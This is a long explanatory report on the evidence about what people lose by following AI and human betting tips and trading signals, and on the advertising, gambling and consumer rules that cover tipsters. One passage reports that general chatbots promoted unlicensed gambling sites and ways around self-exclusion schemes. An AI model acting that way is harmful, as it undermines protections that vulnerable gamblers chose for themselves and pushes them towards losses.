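No published study appears to have measured how much people lose by following AI betting tips or AI trading signals. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on AI advice about other subjects. The evidence on human tipsters is better, and large studies have tracked household finances after betting became legal, but neither shows how AI predictions affect the people who follow them.

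### Experiments on people who receive AI advice

In the closest experiment, reported in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each person then saw one of two portfolios from OpenAI models, one aggressive and one conservative, and could revise their choice.

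After seeing the advice, 81% of participants revised their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, typically making about half of the suggested change. People who saw the aggressive portfolio ended up with more risk and a higher expected return than those who saw the conservative one, but their expected return for the risk they took was not detectably different. Adding a short explanation didn't change how closely people followed the advice.

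The two models had received the same product data, so a saver's risk depended partly on which model advised them. The experiment can't show whether the AI advice was better or worse than none, because every participant received it. It also doesn't show how people respond to false certainty, because neither portfolio came with a stated chance of success.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on something closer to the decision not to bet. The 3,132 participants were asked about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In one experiment, people without the AI declined 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could consult it.

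Another experiment paid 10 cents for a right answer and took away 10 cents for a wrong one.

| With money at stake | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence (out of 100) | 37.7 | 73.5 |

If those percentages cover all six questions, the average participant lost about 8 cents without the AI and 38 cents with it. In a later experiment, the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question and showed the AI's answer automatically, as a tipping app might. People who saw the AI's answer still declined only 7% of the time, compared with 39% for those who didn't.

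These results show how readily people rely on AI, not how often it misleads them, because the researchers deliberately chose questions the model would get wrong. Bettors may also be more cautious, since they know the match hasn't been played yet. The effect on confidence may not be general. In one experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who received AI advice were no more confident in themselves afterwards than people who didn't, although those who relied on the advice more did gain confidence.

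*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) cites figures showing that 19% of retail investors in 13 countries use AI tools to choose or change investments, including 30% of those in the United States. The figures don't show whether these investors earned more or less from using AI.

### What followers of human tipsters lose

*Betting on Australian Rules Football* (Riley, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulated a $2 bet on each of 3,442 tips that 14 experts, mostly sports journalists, published over six seasons. The experts picked the winner 65% of the time, compared with 49% for random picks, but betting on the tips of 13 of the 14 would have lost money.

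Together, the experts' tips lost 6.5% of the money staked and the random picks lost 10%, a difference that could be luck. Two of the experts each picked 115 winners from 156 matches, but one lost $4.56 and the other made $3.10. The experts tended to choose favourites. They were predicting winners rather than looking for generous odds, so a tipster who considered the odds might do better.

*Assessing the bets advertised on Twitter by gambling operators and gambling affiliates* (Houghton and Moss, 2022) covers every bet that ten popular British accounts advertised over two weeks in September 2019. Five accounts belonged to bookmakers and five to affiliates, which present themselves as tipsters or betting communities. Each group advertised about 139 different bets a day, and about one in five won.

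| | Bookmakers | Affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Median decimal odds | 6.0 | 5.67 |
| Loss from staking the same amount on every bet | 20.5% | 12.5% |
| Bet types posted more often than by the other group | Single bets and same-game parlays | Parlays across several events |
| Winning bets the accounts later reported | Under 2% | Just over 20% |
| Losing bets the accounts later reported | None | Under 2% |

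Single bets were the most common type for both groups, but they included long shots such as bets on the first player to score. The affiliates' smaller loss isn't good evidence of skill, because at odds of about 6.0, luck could easily produce a gap of eight percentage points between two groups of roughly 1,900 bets.

Houghton and Moss also simulated followers who chose at random from all the advertised bets. Of 10,000 simulated followers who placed 14 bets, one a day, 30% made a profit, compared with 19% of those who placed 140. At £5 a bet and the affiliates' rate of loss, a follower would lose about £9 on average after 14 bets and about £88 after 140.

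The affiliates' selective reporting made their tips look far more successful than they were. If they reported 20% of their winners and 2% of their losers, about 70% of the results they announced would have been wins, although only about 20% of the bets had won. Followers don't choose bets at random, and the study had no data on which bets they placed, so their losses could have been larger or smaller than random choice would produce.

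In an earlier experiment, *Comparing football bettors' response to social media marketing* (2020), Houghton and Moss showed regular football bettors the same 15 bets twice, once in a bookmaker's tweet and once in an affiliate's. The affiliate's version looked like a tip and could include supporting statistics. For bets on the first goalscorer, the 100 people in the analysis were more confident in the affiliate's version and said they were more likely to bet on it. There was no significant difference for simple bets on the result or for very complex bets, and none in how much people said they would stake. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the statistics from the effect of who posted the tweet, and nobody placed a real bet.

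Tips seem to guide many bets. In the Australian survey by Hing and colleagues, 10.8% of 1,015 regular bettors used paid tipsters, and those users said the tipsters' information influenced "most" to "almost all" of their bets. They also said messages from tipsters prompted them to bet more often than messages from bookmakers did. People with several betting accounts, who bet more anyway, were more likely to use tipsters, so the survey can't show how much of their betting the tips caused.

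### Household finances and day trading

The largest studies compare American states that legalised sports betting at different times. Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2024), in *Gambling Away Stability*, used bank and card transactions from 230,171 households between 2018 and 2023. They compared households in states that had legalised online betting with households in states that hadn't, before and after each legalisation.

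After legalisation, households' net investment through stockbrokers fell by about 14%. Using a second method, the researchers estimated that each dollar deposited with a bookmaker reduced net investment by just under a dollar. Financially constrained households also overdrew their accounts more often, and their credit card balances rose by $368, or 8% of the average balance, relative to those of other households. In the 2026 version of the paper, the effects were concentrated among frequent bettors and households with low savings.

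Brett Hollenbeck and colleagues made a similar comparison of states using credit records. Their analysis included all the adults in the sample, not just gamblers, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Consequences of America's Big Bet on Sports Gambling*. Fortune reports that average credit scores were 0.3% lower four years after legalisation, and that bankruptcies, debt collections and missed car loan payments increased.

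A fall of 0.3% is only about two points on a score of 700, but this is an average across all adults, and bettors' scores may have fallen much more. In a survey by Siena/St. Bonaventure (2026), 27% of Americans had an active online sports betting account. If they accounted for the whole fall, their scores fell by about eight points on average. The harm may be concentrated in an even smaller group. Fortune cites a Connecticut study in which problem and at-risk gamblers made up 7% of residents but provided 71% of the state's legal gambling revenue.

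The gambling industry disputes these findings. Jennifer Shatley, who directs an industry group on responsible gambling, told Fortune that the pandemic could have distorted the data. Comparing states that legalised betting at different times removes much of this distortion, but some remains if the pandemic affected those states differently. Joe Maloney of the American Gaming Association said that customers see betting as entertainment, not as an investment with a positive expected return. But more than a quarter of Generation Z respondents treated sports betting as part of their long-term financial strategy in a survey of 1,000 retail investors by the investment company Betterment, also cited by Fortune.

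The best-known evidence on traders is *Day Trading for a Living?* (2020), in which Fernando Chague, Rodrigo De-Losso and Bruno Giovannetti studied people who began day trading Brazilian stock index futures between 2013 and 2015. Of those who continued for more than 300 days, 97% lost money and 1.1% earned more than the minimum wage.

None of these studies isolates the effect of tips. When a state legalises online betting, its residents get bookmakers, sign-up bonuses, advertising and tips at about the same time. Bank records show a deposit to FanDuel but not whether a tip prompted it, and trading records don't show whether someone was following a signal. The household data from Baker and colleagues end in September 2023, before FanDuel launched its AceAI assistant. The studies show that betting and day trading can be costly, so a product that leads people to do more of either could cause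 serious harm.

### How false certainty could increase losses

Exaggerated probabilities could lead people to stake too much. Suppose a tipster says a bet at odds of 2.00 has a 70% chance of winning, when the real chance is 52%. Under the Kelly rule for setting stakes, a bettor who knew the real chance would risk 4% of the bankroll, while one who believed the tipster would risk 40%. The table shows what happens to $1,000 if 52 of 100 such bets win.

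| Chance the bettor assumes | Share of bankroll staked | $1,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4% | $1,083 |
| 60% | 20% | $292 |
| 70% | 40% | $0.89 |

All three bettors have the same winning tips, but the one who assumes 60% still loses most of the money, despite moving only halfway from an even chance to the tipster's claimed 70%. However, few casual bettors use the Kelly rule, and someone who always stakes $20 would avoid this problem. Houghton and Moss's experiment also found no significant effect on stakes, so there is no direct evidence yet that tips cause harm in this way.

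There is better evidence that prompts to bet make people bet more. In *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned regular Australian bettors either to opt out of bookmakers' direct messages or to keep receiving them. Over two weeks, the group that opted out placed 23% fewer bets, staked 39% less and reported 67% fewer short-term harms, such as distress about their betting.

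The true effect may be smaller. The researchers excluded 151 people from the opt-out group because they hadn't sent proof of opting out, which left only 96. Those 96 may already have been more willing to cut down. The result also may not apply to tips, because the messages came from bookmakers and often offered bonuses, while a tip gives bettors a reason to think the bet will win. If tips have a similar effect, the losses could be large. At odds of 1.909, a bettor with no skill who places ten $20 bets a week loses about $470 a year on average, and one who places thirty loses about $1,420.

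A bettor who trusts a tipster may also keep betting longer after losing, because a false win rate makes continuing seem sensible and a losing run seem like bad luck. Suppose someone is $200 behind and stakes $20 a bet at odds of 2.00. If they believe that 70% of the tips win, they expect to recover the money in 25 bets. If the true rate is 52%, it will take 250 bets on average, and if it is 50% or lower, they can't expect to recover it at all.

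Many bettors already chase their losses; in the Siena/St. Bonaventure survey, 60% of online sports bettors said they had "chased" a bet. *Wins, Windfalls and Willpower*, an Australian study of nearly 25,000 bettors' records described by Edelstein (2026), found that losing bettors turned to longer odds. Riley and colleagues suggest that being right is rewarding in itself, so a tipster who picks mostly favourites could keep followers interested even as those followers lose money. *Lived experiences of gambling in teenage boys and young men*, an interview study from Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, found that following tipsters strengthened participants' belief that they could manage gambling through strategy. One 24-year-old said a free month of winning tips "massively influences you", although he knew that tipsters "only post their wins".

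Subscription fees can cost a casual bettor more than the bets do. Baker and colleagues found that households that bet deposited an average of $180 a quarter with bookmakers, or $60 a month, while a MonsterGPT subscription costs $77 a month. In a YouGov survey, 39% of American gamblers said they would be willing to pay for an AI betting tool if a person or company they trusted promoted it. Affiliates with loyal audiences are well placed to do this.

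Tips can also lead people into fraud, as the SEC says they did at the AI Wealth investment club. Someone used to claims of 80% accuracy may find a promise of steady profits less suspicious, though nobody seems to have tested this. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) reports that the general chatbots Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok promoted unlicensed gambling sites and ways around self-exclusion schemes, which people join to stop themselves from gambling.

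### Whether accurate advice could reduce losses

AI advice could also save people money if it led them to skip bad bets. A bettor with no skill who places 500 bets of $20 a year at odds of 1.909 loses about $455 on average. If they skipped 400 of those bets because of a chatbot's advice, their average loss would fall to $91, a saving of $364. They would keep all of that if the chatbot were free, but a year of Rithmm's basic plan costs $360, almost as much as they would save.

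People might well follow an AI's advice to hold back. In the pension experiment, savers moved towards the conservative portfolio as well as the aggressive one, so AI can apparently persuade people to take less risk. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people with access to AI rarely declined to answer, but their AI was there to supply an answer, and they didn't test what people do when it advises them not to give one.

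AI may also be good at recognising fraud. Powdthavee ran 3,360 conversations in which seven leading models advised on twelve legitimate, risky or fraudulent investments, and compared their advice with the judgments of 1,201 people. The models detected fraud better than the people, and resisted pressure from investors who already believed in a fraudulent scheme. A chatbot with that ability could have warned members of AI Wealth if they had asked it before sending money.

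The evidence from automated investment services is mixed. Choi and colleagues cite one study in which the services improved diversification and returns for the risk taken, and another in which they increased trading. Investment advisers have an easier job than tipsters, because a diversified portfolio can be expected to grow without any forecasting skill, while the best advice for most bettors is to bet less.

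### A trial that could tell

A randomised trial could separate the effect of AI tips from the habits of the people who choose to buy them. Researchers could recruit adults who already bet regularly and want to subscribe to an AI tipping service, then assign them to three groups for a football season. The first group would not get the service until the season ended. The second would get it as the company sells it. The third would get forecasts from the same model, but with calibrated probabilities and clear advice to skip any bet without an edge.

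If the second group lost more than the waiting group, the service would be harming its customers. If the third group lost less than the waiting group, accurate advice would be protecting them. If both groups that received tips lost more than the waiting group, tips would be harmful even with calibrated probabilities. Any difference between the second and third groups would reflect both the exaggerated probabilities and the lack of advice to skip bets. A fourth group that received calibrated probabilities without that advice could separate the two effects.

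Profit and loss would be a noisy measure. Someone with no skill who places 100 bets of $20 at odds of 1.909 loses $91 on average, but luck typically moves the result by about $190 in either direction. The main measure should be each person's expected loss plus any fees. Researchers could estimate the expected loss on each bet by comparing the odds the person took with the closing odds after removing the bookmaker's margin. They should also record the number of bets, stake sizes, betting after losses and scores on a standard questionnaire about gambling problems. Bookmaker and bank records would be more reliable than people's memories and cover people with several accounts.

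The trial would have to be large, because a few people bet far more than everyone else. If the standard deviation of expected losses were twice the average, each group would need about 1,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference. Data on how much each person bet beforehand would reduce that number. Researchers should publish their analysis plan in advance and count everyone in their original group, including people who ignore the tips. Otherwise, they would repeat the main weakness of the experiment by Rockloff and colleagues.

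A tipping company has little reason to cooperate with a trial that could show its product harms customers. Researchers could instead buy subscriptions and give them to randomly chosen volunteers, although they would need to build the calibrated version of the product themselves. They would also have to decide whether to admit people with gambling problems. Excluding them would be safer, but the trial would then miss many of the people most likely to be harmed.

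## Advertising and gambling rules for tipsters

Britain has rules written specifically for tipsters in section 21 of its code for television and radio advertisements, which the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces. As the code stood in June 2025, a tipster could mention past winners on air only if every tip the service offered on the same day or in the same period had been proofed, for example by lodging it with a solicitor beforehand. A tipster who sent customers 100 tips but lodged only the 40 safest therefore could not advertise the record of those 40 on air.

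The code also bans claims about notional profits, which presumably include winnings from imaginary bets on last season's matches. Claims about real profits must be proportionate and representative. Tipsters can't offer money-back guarantees, and they can't suggest that success is guaranteed or that customers could earn a long-term income from the tips.

Tipsters who run a second service must make the link between the two clear, which makes it harder to start several services and promote the luckiest. A tipster can advertise a winning parlay only if they tipped those selections as a combination beforehand. Broadcasters must hold the tipster's real name and address, so the founder of Leans.ai, who uses an alias, would have to give both to a British broadcaster.

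Claims about profits or wins must not refer to odds, probably to stop tipsters from boasting about a single long shot. But this rule could make a claim harder to judge, because a television advertisement can give a win rate without the odds viewers need to work out whether the tips made money.

### Advertisements online and in print

A tipping app is more likely to advertise on Instagram than on television, and the two are covered by different codes. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) writes the code that covers Instagram, and acknowledges that its gambling section doesn't deal specifically with tipsters. Tipsters must still follow the code's general rules, which ban misleading advertisements and require advertisers to hold evidence for an objective claim before making it.

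CAP's guidance *Betting tipster services* explains how to follow those rules. It covers tips on any sport, as well as betting systems that teach customers to choose their own bets. Like the broadcast code, it calls for proofing, but it asks for more financial detail. A tipster who advertises a track record must state the period and the total stakes. If the profits depend on odds better than the starting price (the odds when the race begins), the tipster should be able to prove that customers had enough time to take them. Tipsters also shouldn't claim that their predictions are very likely or certain to win.

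The online rules cover unpaid posts on a company's own accounts. Browne Jacobson's *Star players, big stakes* describes a case in which the ASA rejected the gambling company Midnight's argument that its social media feed was editorial content. The ASA also investigated Instagram posts by the odds comparison site Oddschecker. One post listed Harry Kane as the most backed player to win the 2026 Ballon d'Or, football's main individual award, with "32% of bets". A reader could easily mistake that figure for a 32% chance of winning.

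### The Isiris and Paul Coleman rulings

In 2012, the ASA ruled on a newspaper advertisement for Isiris, a horse racing tipster. The advertisement claimed an 86% strike rate and a profit of £14,505 from "just 28 bets" over 12 weeks. Lord Lipsey, a member of the House of Lords, challenged it on eight points, and the ASA upheld four.

Isiris had lodged its tips with the Racing Post, whose records confirmed the profit, at least on paper. But the advertisement also mentioned stakes of £100 a point, and readers would have assumed that each bet cost about £100. The bets ranged from £800 to £1,200. At £100 a bet and the same rate of return, 28 bets would have earned about £1,880. The ASA also found that Isiris had counted some separate bets as one.

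Small print at the bottom gave the total stakes (£21,600) and a starting bank of £1,000, but the ASA ruled that this wasn't prominent enough. The bank was also so small relative to the bets that one early loss would have taken most or all of it. Four of the 28 bets neither won nor placed, so if the same results had come in a random order, the first bet would have been one of those four about one time in seven.

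Isiris called its tips "a near certainty" and said members expected to make over £100 a day. It defended these claims as fact and pointed out that new members signed a form acknowledging that profits weren't guaranteed. The ASA ruled that the claims exaggerated the chance of winning. A disclaimer that customers see when they sign up doesn't correct the advertisement that persuaded them to join.

The ASA accepted the 86% figure because the advertisement explained that it included each-way bets. An each-way bet is half on a horse to win and half on it to place, which usually means finishing in the first few. Suppose a bettor stakes £10 on each half at odds of 4.00, and the place half pays a fifth of the winning profit. If the horse places but doesn't win, the bettor gets back £16 of the £20 staked, so the bet counts towards the strike rate even though it loses £4.

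The ASA also accepted a statement that members could make over £85,000 in the next 17 months if the recent results continued, although it objected to the suggestion that £100 bets would be enough. It reasoned that Racing Post readers would recognise the figure as an extrapolation. Even if they did, 28 bets are far too few to support a 17-month forecast. The ASA checked whether the past profits were accurate but did not assess whether they were evidence of skill.

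The other ruling concerned a website, seen in February 2021, on which Paul Coleman sold membership of a betting syndicate. The site offered a "100% Lifetime Money-Back Guarantee" and a "regular income" to people worried about losing their jobs. A customer who had made no profit in four months complained that Coleman hadn't given them a refund. The ASA upheld the complaint because Coleman had no evidence that he had paid the refund. It also ruled that the site irresponsibly presented gambling as an alternative to employment.

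The rules would have barred Coleman from offering the guarantee on television. He could have offered it online if he had paid the refunds. But even an honest guarantee returns only the fee, not the money lost on bets, and a seller with no skill can afford to offer one. If he sends 500 customers a tip on one team and another 500 a tip on its opponent, half of them will win whichever team wins, so he can refund the losers and keep the winners' fees.

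### An AI service that advertises "76% winners"

If a new AI service advertises "76% winners" on Instagram, the claim could be accurate for several reasons, and CAP's guidance would probably not apply to all of them in the same way.

| Basis for the claim | Likely result |
|---|---|
| 152 of all 200 tips sent in three months won, and an accountancy firm had received every tip beforehand | Acceptable if the advertisement states the period and total stakes |
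| 38 of 50 tips won in the service's best month | Misleading if it implies that other months were similar |
| The AI picked 76% of winners when tested on last season's matches | Unsupported, because nobody lodged the tips before the matches |
| Customers received different tips from a chatbot, and 76% of a sample won | Unsupported unless the company lodged all the tips |

The first service has followed the guidance on track records, but its customers could still be losing money. At odds of 1.25, someone who staked £10 on each of its 200 tips would have bet £2,000 and got back £1,900. The guidance requires the seller to state the £2,000 but doesn't explicitly require it to state the £100 loss. The ASA could still find the advertisement misleading because it left out something people needed to know.

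CAP asks sellers of betting systems for proofing data that shows which bets the system selected and which it rejected. An AI company can't produce that data by back-testing its model on a season that ended before the company built it. The American rules for futures advisers are more lenient on back-tests and allow hypothetical results with a warning.

Chatbots make proofing harder because their tips can vary from one customer to the next. In the Isiris case, the ASA could check one list because every member received the same tips. If a chatbot gives 10,000 customers three tips a day each, the company has to lodge 30,000 a day. Software could do this automatically, but the company would also need to record when it changed the model, because last year's model's results are little evidence of how this year's will perform. CAP's guidance doesn't mention AI, but it requires the proofed tips to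 relate to the advertised service.

The ban on calling a prediction very likely to win could also apply to honest forecasts, because the guidance doesn't distinguish calibrated probabilities from exaggerated ones. A heavy favourite may really have a 76% chance of winning, and telling customers so is useful to them.

### British sanctions and their limits

The ASA can't impose fines. It told Coleman not to repeat the advertisement in its current form, and it banned the Isiris claims in similar terms. CAP now cites at least four more ASA rulings against Isiris in its advice, made between May 2013 and November 2015. Those rulings involved incomplete proofing, dates chosen to make the results look better, and odds that customers might not have been able to get.

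The ASA can publicly name an advertiser that ignores a ruling, ask online platforms to remove its paid advertisements or refer it to Trading Standards, the local consumer protection officers. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine any trader that breaks consumer law up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the authority has to choose its cases, and a tipster with a few hundred subscribers is an unlikely target. Sellers based abroad are also difficult to punish because they may have no assets in Britain.

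Bookmakers risk more than tipsters if they breach the advertising codes, because they can lose their licences. The Gambling Commission's *Compliance with advertising codes* makes following the codes a licence condition for every type of operator except lotteries. Bookmakers are also responsible for affiliates who advertise on their behalf. Tipsters who live on subscriptions have no licence. SBC News (2016) explained that the commission didn't count affiliates, or newspapers that print tips, as betting intermediaries, who would need one.

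In September 2026, the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) called the partly self-regulatory system insufficient and recommended a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising. *House of Lords committee urges near-total ban on gambling advertising* (Evans, 2026) reports that the committee also wants the Gambling Commission to replace the ASA as the main regulator of these advertisements. Subscription tipsters would still have no licence for the commission to revoke unless the government also changed who needs one.

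### The FTC's substantiation rule

The United States has no national advertising code for tipsters. The main federal rule is the Federal Trade Commission's requirement, explained in a 1984 policy statement, that advertisers have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. An advertiser that mentions a particular kind of evidence, such as an independent audit, must have that evidence. Otherwise, the amount of evidence required depends on the product, the claim, the benefits if the claim is true, the harm if it is false, the cost of getting evidence and what experts would consider reasonable.

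Most of these factors count against a tipster who keeps poor records. Writing down every tip before the match costs almost nothing, and a customer who believes a false win rate can lose far more than the subscription fee. An expert would also want a large sample, since even a tipster who really wins 56% of bets needs about 1,200 bets to be distinguished from one who only breaks even.

The FTC considers the overall impression an advertisement gives. A claim of "76% winners" could therefore be deceptive even if the figure is accurate, because many people would take it to mean that following the tips makes money.

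The FTC has applied the rule to an AI company's earnings claims. It accused Air AI and its owners of falsely telling buyers that they were likely to earn substantial sums and were protected by a refund guarantee. The proposed settlement would ban the company and its owners from making earnings claims without adequate evidence. It includes an $18 million judgment, but they would pay only $50,000 because they can't afford more.

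Recovering customers' money from a tipping app could be harder still. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC couldn't use one of its main powers to seek repayment in court. In the Air AI case, the FTC relied partly on separate rules about telemarketing and business opportunities, but those rules may not cover an app that sells only subscriptions to tips.

Among state consumer laws, Nevada's comes close to the British requirement for evidence. As worded in the Nevada Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 167* (1997), a business commits a deceptive practice if it advertises a "quantifiable fact" without already having objective evidence, or if it fails to hand over that evidence within six working days of an official request. A tipster with proofed records could easily meet that deadline.

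### Whether states license tipsters

State gambling regulators mainly license companies that take bets, and some also register the affiliates those companies pay. A tipster who neither takes bets nor is paid by a company that does usually needs no gambling licence.

Nevada has regulated some tipsters as telephone sellers. Nevada Legislature's *Solicitation by Telephone* requires businesses to register if they phone people to sell "information or opinions relating to sporting events", or if they sell it by phone to people who respond to their advertisements. The 1997 act also made these sellers get a work card from the local sheriff. Newspaper and magazine publishers and licensed broadcasters are exempt. The law appears not to cover an app that never phones anyone.

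In November 2018, Nevada's Gaming Control Board proposed a broader law that would register anyone who gives betting advice for payment, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by lawyers. By the time a state senate committee considered the bill in 2019, the board had changed its mind. Its chairwoman, Sandra Douglass Morgan, told the committee that tipsters might use registration as a state endorsement, the Las Vegas Sun reported. An amendment removed the registration requirement. Senator Keith Pickard objected that without a register, officials wouldn't know who the tipsters were until somebody complained.

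Both had a point. If a tipster advertised 76% winners beside the words "Registered with the Nevada Gaming Control Board", many customers would assume the board had checked the figure. A register that required proofed results would deserve more trust, but somebody would have to pay for the checking.

### Massachusetts and New York examine bookmakers' AI

Massachusetts bars bookmakers and their vendors from advising individual customers to place a specific bet. This may be why FanDuel says it designed AceAI not to give recommendations. The rule doesn't cover independent tipsters, who can recommend any bet.

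In September 2026, a New York Times investigation reported that DraftKings used AI to aim promotions at customers who were likely to lose. The company's internal "elasticity" measure predicted how much a gambler would bet in response to an offer, according to Fang (2026) in Taiwan's SUN Media. DraftKings denies that its marketing is unfair. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report* that the Massachusetts Gaming Commission told its staff to question DraftKings and survey every other licensed bookmaker.

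The commission sent its questions on October 9 and asked for answers by November 3. *Massachusetts Sets AI Disclosure Deadline For Sportsbooks* (Mullan, 2026) describes a very broad request, covering any system that uses data or statistics to make recommendations or to influence decisions about customers, bets, promotions or risk, even if an employee has the final say. An assistant such as AceAI would clearly count. But companies could decline to answer, and the commission promised to keep the answers confidential while it used them to develop a policy on AI.

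No public account of the answers seems to have appeared by early December. On December 4, the commission's summary of six research studies recommended limits on gambling advertising. It also found that regular gamblers often know little about how gambling works, according to Tupikova (2026) in *Massachusetts Research Summary Urges Gambling Advertising Curbs*.

On October 9, New York's gambling regulator formally proposed a ban on using AI to customise bonuses or bets (Pearson, 2026, *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction*). A second rule would make bookmakers identify customers at risk and check in with them. The AI ban would apply to every gambling licensee in the state (Tupikova, 2026, *New York Proposes Banning AI-Tailored Gambling Offers*). It could therefore stop a bookmaker's chatbot from suggesting a parlay based on a customer's betting history,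 even if the chatbot stated the parlay's chances accurately. An unlicensed subscription service could still make the same suggestion and exaggerate the chances. Maine has no rule on AI in gambling, though its regulator says it is monitoring the subject (Tupikova, 2026, *Maine Has No Rule on AI in Gambling*).

### Lawsuits over what customers can win

Customers have also sued bookmakers, but mostly over promotions. ReadWrite describes a proposed class action in Boston that accuses DraftKings of using AI to target gamblers, not of exaggerating their chances of winning.

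An earlier Massachusetts case involved advertising that was closer to a claim about winning. In December 2023, lawyers from the Public Health Advocacy Institute sued DraftKings over advertisements for a $1,000 bonus. They alleged that a new customer had to deposit $5,000 and bet $25,000 within 90 days to get the full amount. On standard bets at odds of 1.909, a customer betting $25,000 would lose about $1,100 on average, which is more than the bonus.

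Prediction markets face similar suits. One proposed class action, filed in November 2025, alleges that Kalshi led customers to believe they were trading against other ordinary people when they were often trading against professional firms. Kalshi denies misleading them. The difference matters because a professional's price is harder to beat than an amateur's.

The customers in both cases can point to facts that can be checked, such as the terms of a bonus or the identity of a trading partner. Someone who lost money on an AI tip with a "70% chance" would find it harder to prove a complaint, because tips that really have a 70% chance still lose three times in ten.

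### European consumer law and the AI Act

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to any business that sells to consumers, including one that sells tips. It bans false or deceptive claims about a product, including claims about the results customers can expect, if they are likely to affect what customers buy. An accurate statement can break the rule if it is presented deceptively. Courts and regulators can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat it as inaccurate if the trader has none.

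In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that a misleading claim is unfair even if the trader took proper care. An Austrian travel company had advertised that it alone could offer rooms at certain hotels on certain dates. It believed this because its contracts with the hotels guaranteed it, but the hotels had also given rooms to a competitor. Under this ruling, sincere belief would not be a defence for a founder who advertised a false 76% win rate.

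The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, including claiming that a product can "facilitate winning in games of chance". It is debatable whether this covers sports betting, since a knowledgeable bettor can do better than a careless one. But the EU's directive on electronic commerce treats betting as a game of chance. Courts might well hesitate to read the blacklist the same way, because that would ban the main selling point of every tipping service, including the rare one that works. Britain kept the ban after leaving the EU.

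The EU's AI Act is less useful against an overconfident tip. It bans an AI system that uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques, but only if the system also seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The harm can be financial. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

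Suppose an app gives a bet a 70% chance of winning when the real chance is 52%, and a customer loses €20 on it. The tip may have changed the customer's decision, but €20 is hardly significant harm. If the developers didn't know the model was overconfident, it would also be hard to call the technique purposeful.

The case would be stronger if the company had tested several versions of its chatbot, found that the one with exaggerated probabilities made heavy gamblers double their stakes, and chosen that version for them. The Act's separate ban on exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation might then apply too. The ban doesn't name gambling addiction, so a regulator would have to show that addiction fits one of those categories.

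The EU AI Act requires appropriate accuracy only from systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess creditworthiness. Its high-risk list doesn't include systems that give the public betting tips or trading signals. Consumer law therefore looks like the better way to challenge an ordinary case of false certainty.

### Whether a tip is protected opinion

Tipsters can argue that a tip is an opinion. Nobody can observe whether a team's chance was really 70%, and people are free to publish mistaken views about sport. Making tipsters register would also let the state decide who may sell those views. The Mondaq article asks whether Nevada would go on to regulate people who write advice books on blackjack and poker.

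This is a good argument against licensing tipsters, but a weaker one against regulating their advertising. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the US Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. A state can therefore punish a tipster for falsely claiming "76% winners" without restricting the tips themselves. Nevada's 1997 wording similarly requires evidence for quantifiable facts but exempts general opinions about quality or value, if the seller doesn't mean to mislead. A tipster would need evidence for "152 of our last 200 tips won" but not for "We think Arsenal are good value."

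Calling a claim an opinion doesn't always protect it legally. *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) concerned a newspaper column that implied a high school wrestling coach had lied under oath. The Supreme Court refused to exempt opinions from defamation law if they imply false facts. Advertising law is a different field, but the reasoning applies easily there too. A tipster who writes "in our opinion, the most accurate AI in football" is implying that someone has compared it with the others.

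Free speech law limits how much evidence a regulator can demand. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), a pomegranate juice company raised a free speech defence against the FTC's rules on health claims. A federal appeals court let the FTC require one randomised trial for claims about treating or preventing disease, but not two in every case. A regulator could probably require a tipster to keep a complete record, but might have trouble justifying a rule that only tipsters with several thousand results could advertise.

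Stated probabilities fall between opinion and fact. A single 65% forecast can't be disproved, but 300 of them imply about 195 wins. If only 160 win, luck is a very poor explanation, because accurate forecasts of independent matches would produce 160 or fewer wins less than once in 30,000 such runs. A company that keeps advertising its probabilities as accurate after those results is making a factual claim that its own records contradict.

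The rules are less clear when a chatbot calls a bet "a lock" in a private conversation with a subscriber. The British codes cover advertisements, and this message is part of a product the customer has already bought. For the same reason, US law could protect it more than an advertisement. The EU directive applies before, during and after a sale, so it could cover a message that affected the customer's decision to renew. The rules are clearer for a free tip from an affiliate, because it also advertises a bookmaker.

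## What honest disclosure would require

Most rules covering tipsters ban misleading claims but don't make sellers tell customers how likely they are to lose. Financial regulators have gone further in two cases. European brokers must publish the share of customers who lose money on one risky product, and India has an agency that checks the returns investment advisers advertise.

### Europe's loss-rate warnings

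A contract for difference (CFD) is a bet on the price of something the customer doesn't own, such as a share or a currency. The customer puts down a deposit but gains or loses as much as if they had bought the asset outright. If a £100 deposit supports a £2,000 position, a 5% fall in the price wipes out the deposit.

In May 2018, the EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2018), restricted the sale of CFDs to ordinary customers and required brokers to state prominently what percentage of their retail accounts lose money on them. It also set minimum deposits, from 3.33% of the position for major currencies to 50% for cryptocurrencies, banned bonuses, and stopped customers from losing more than the money in their accounts.

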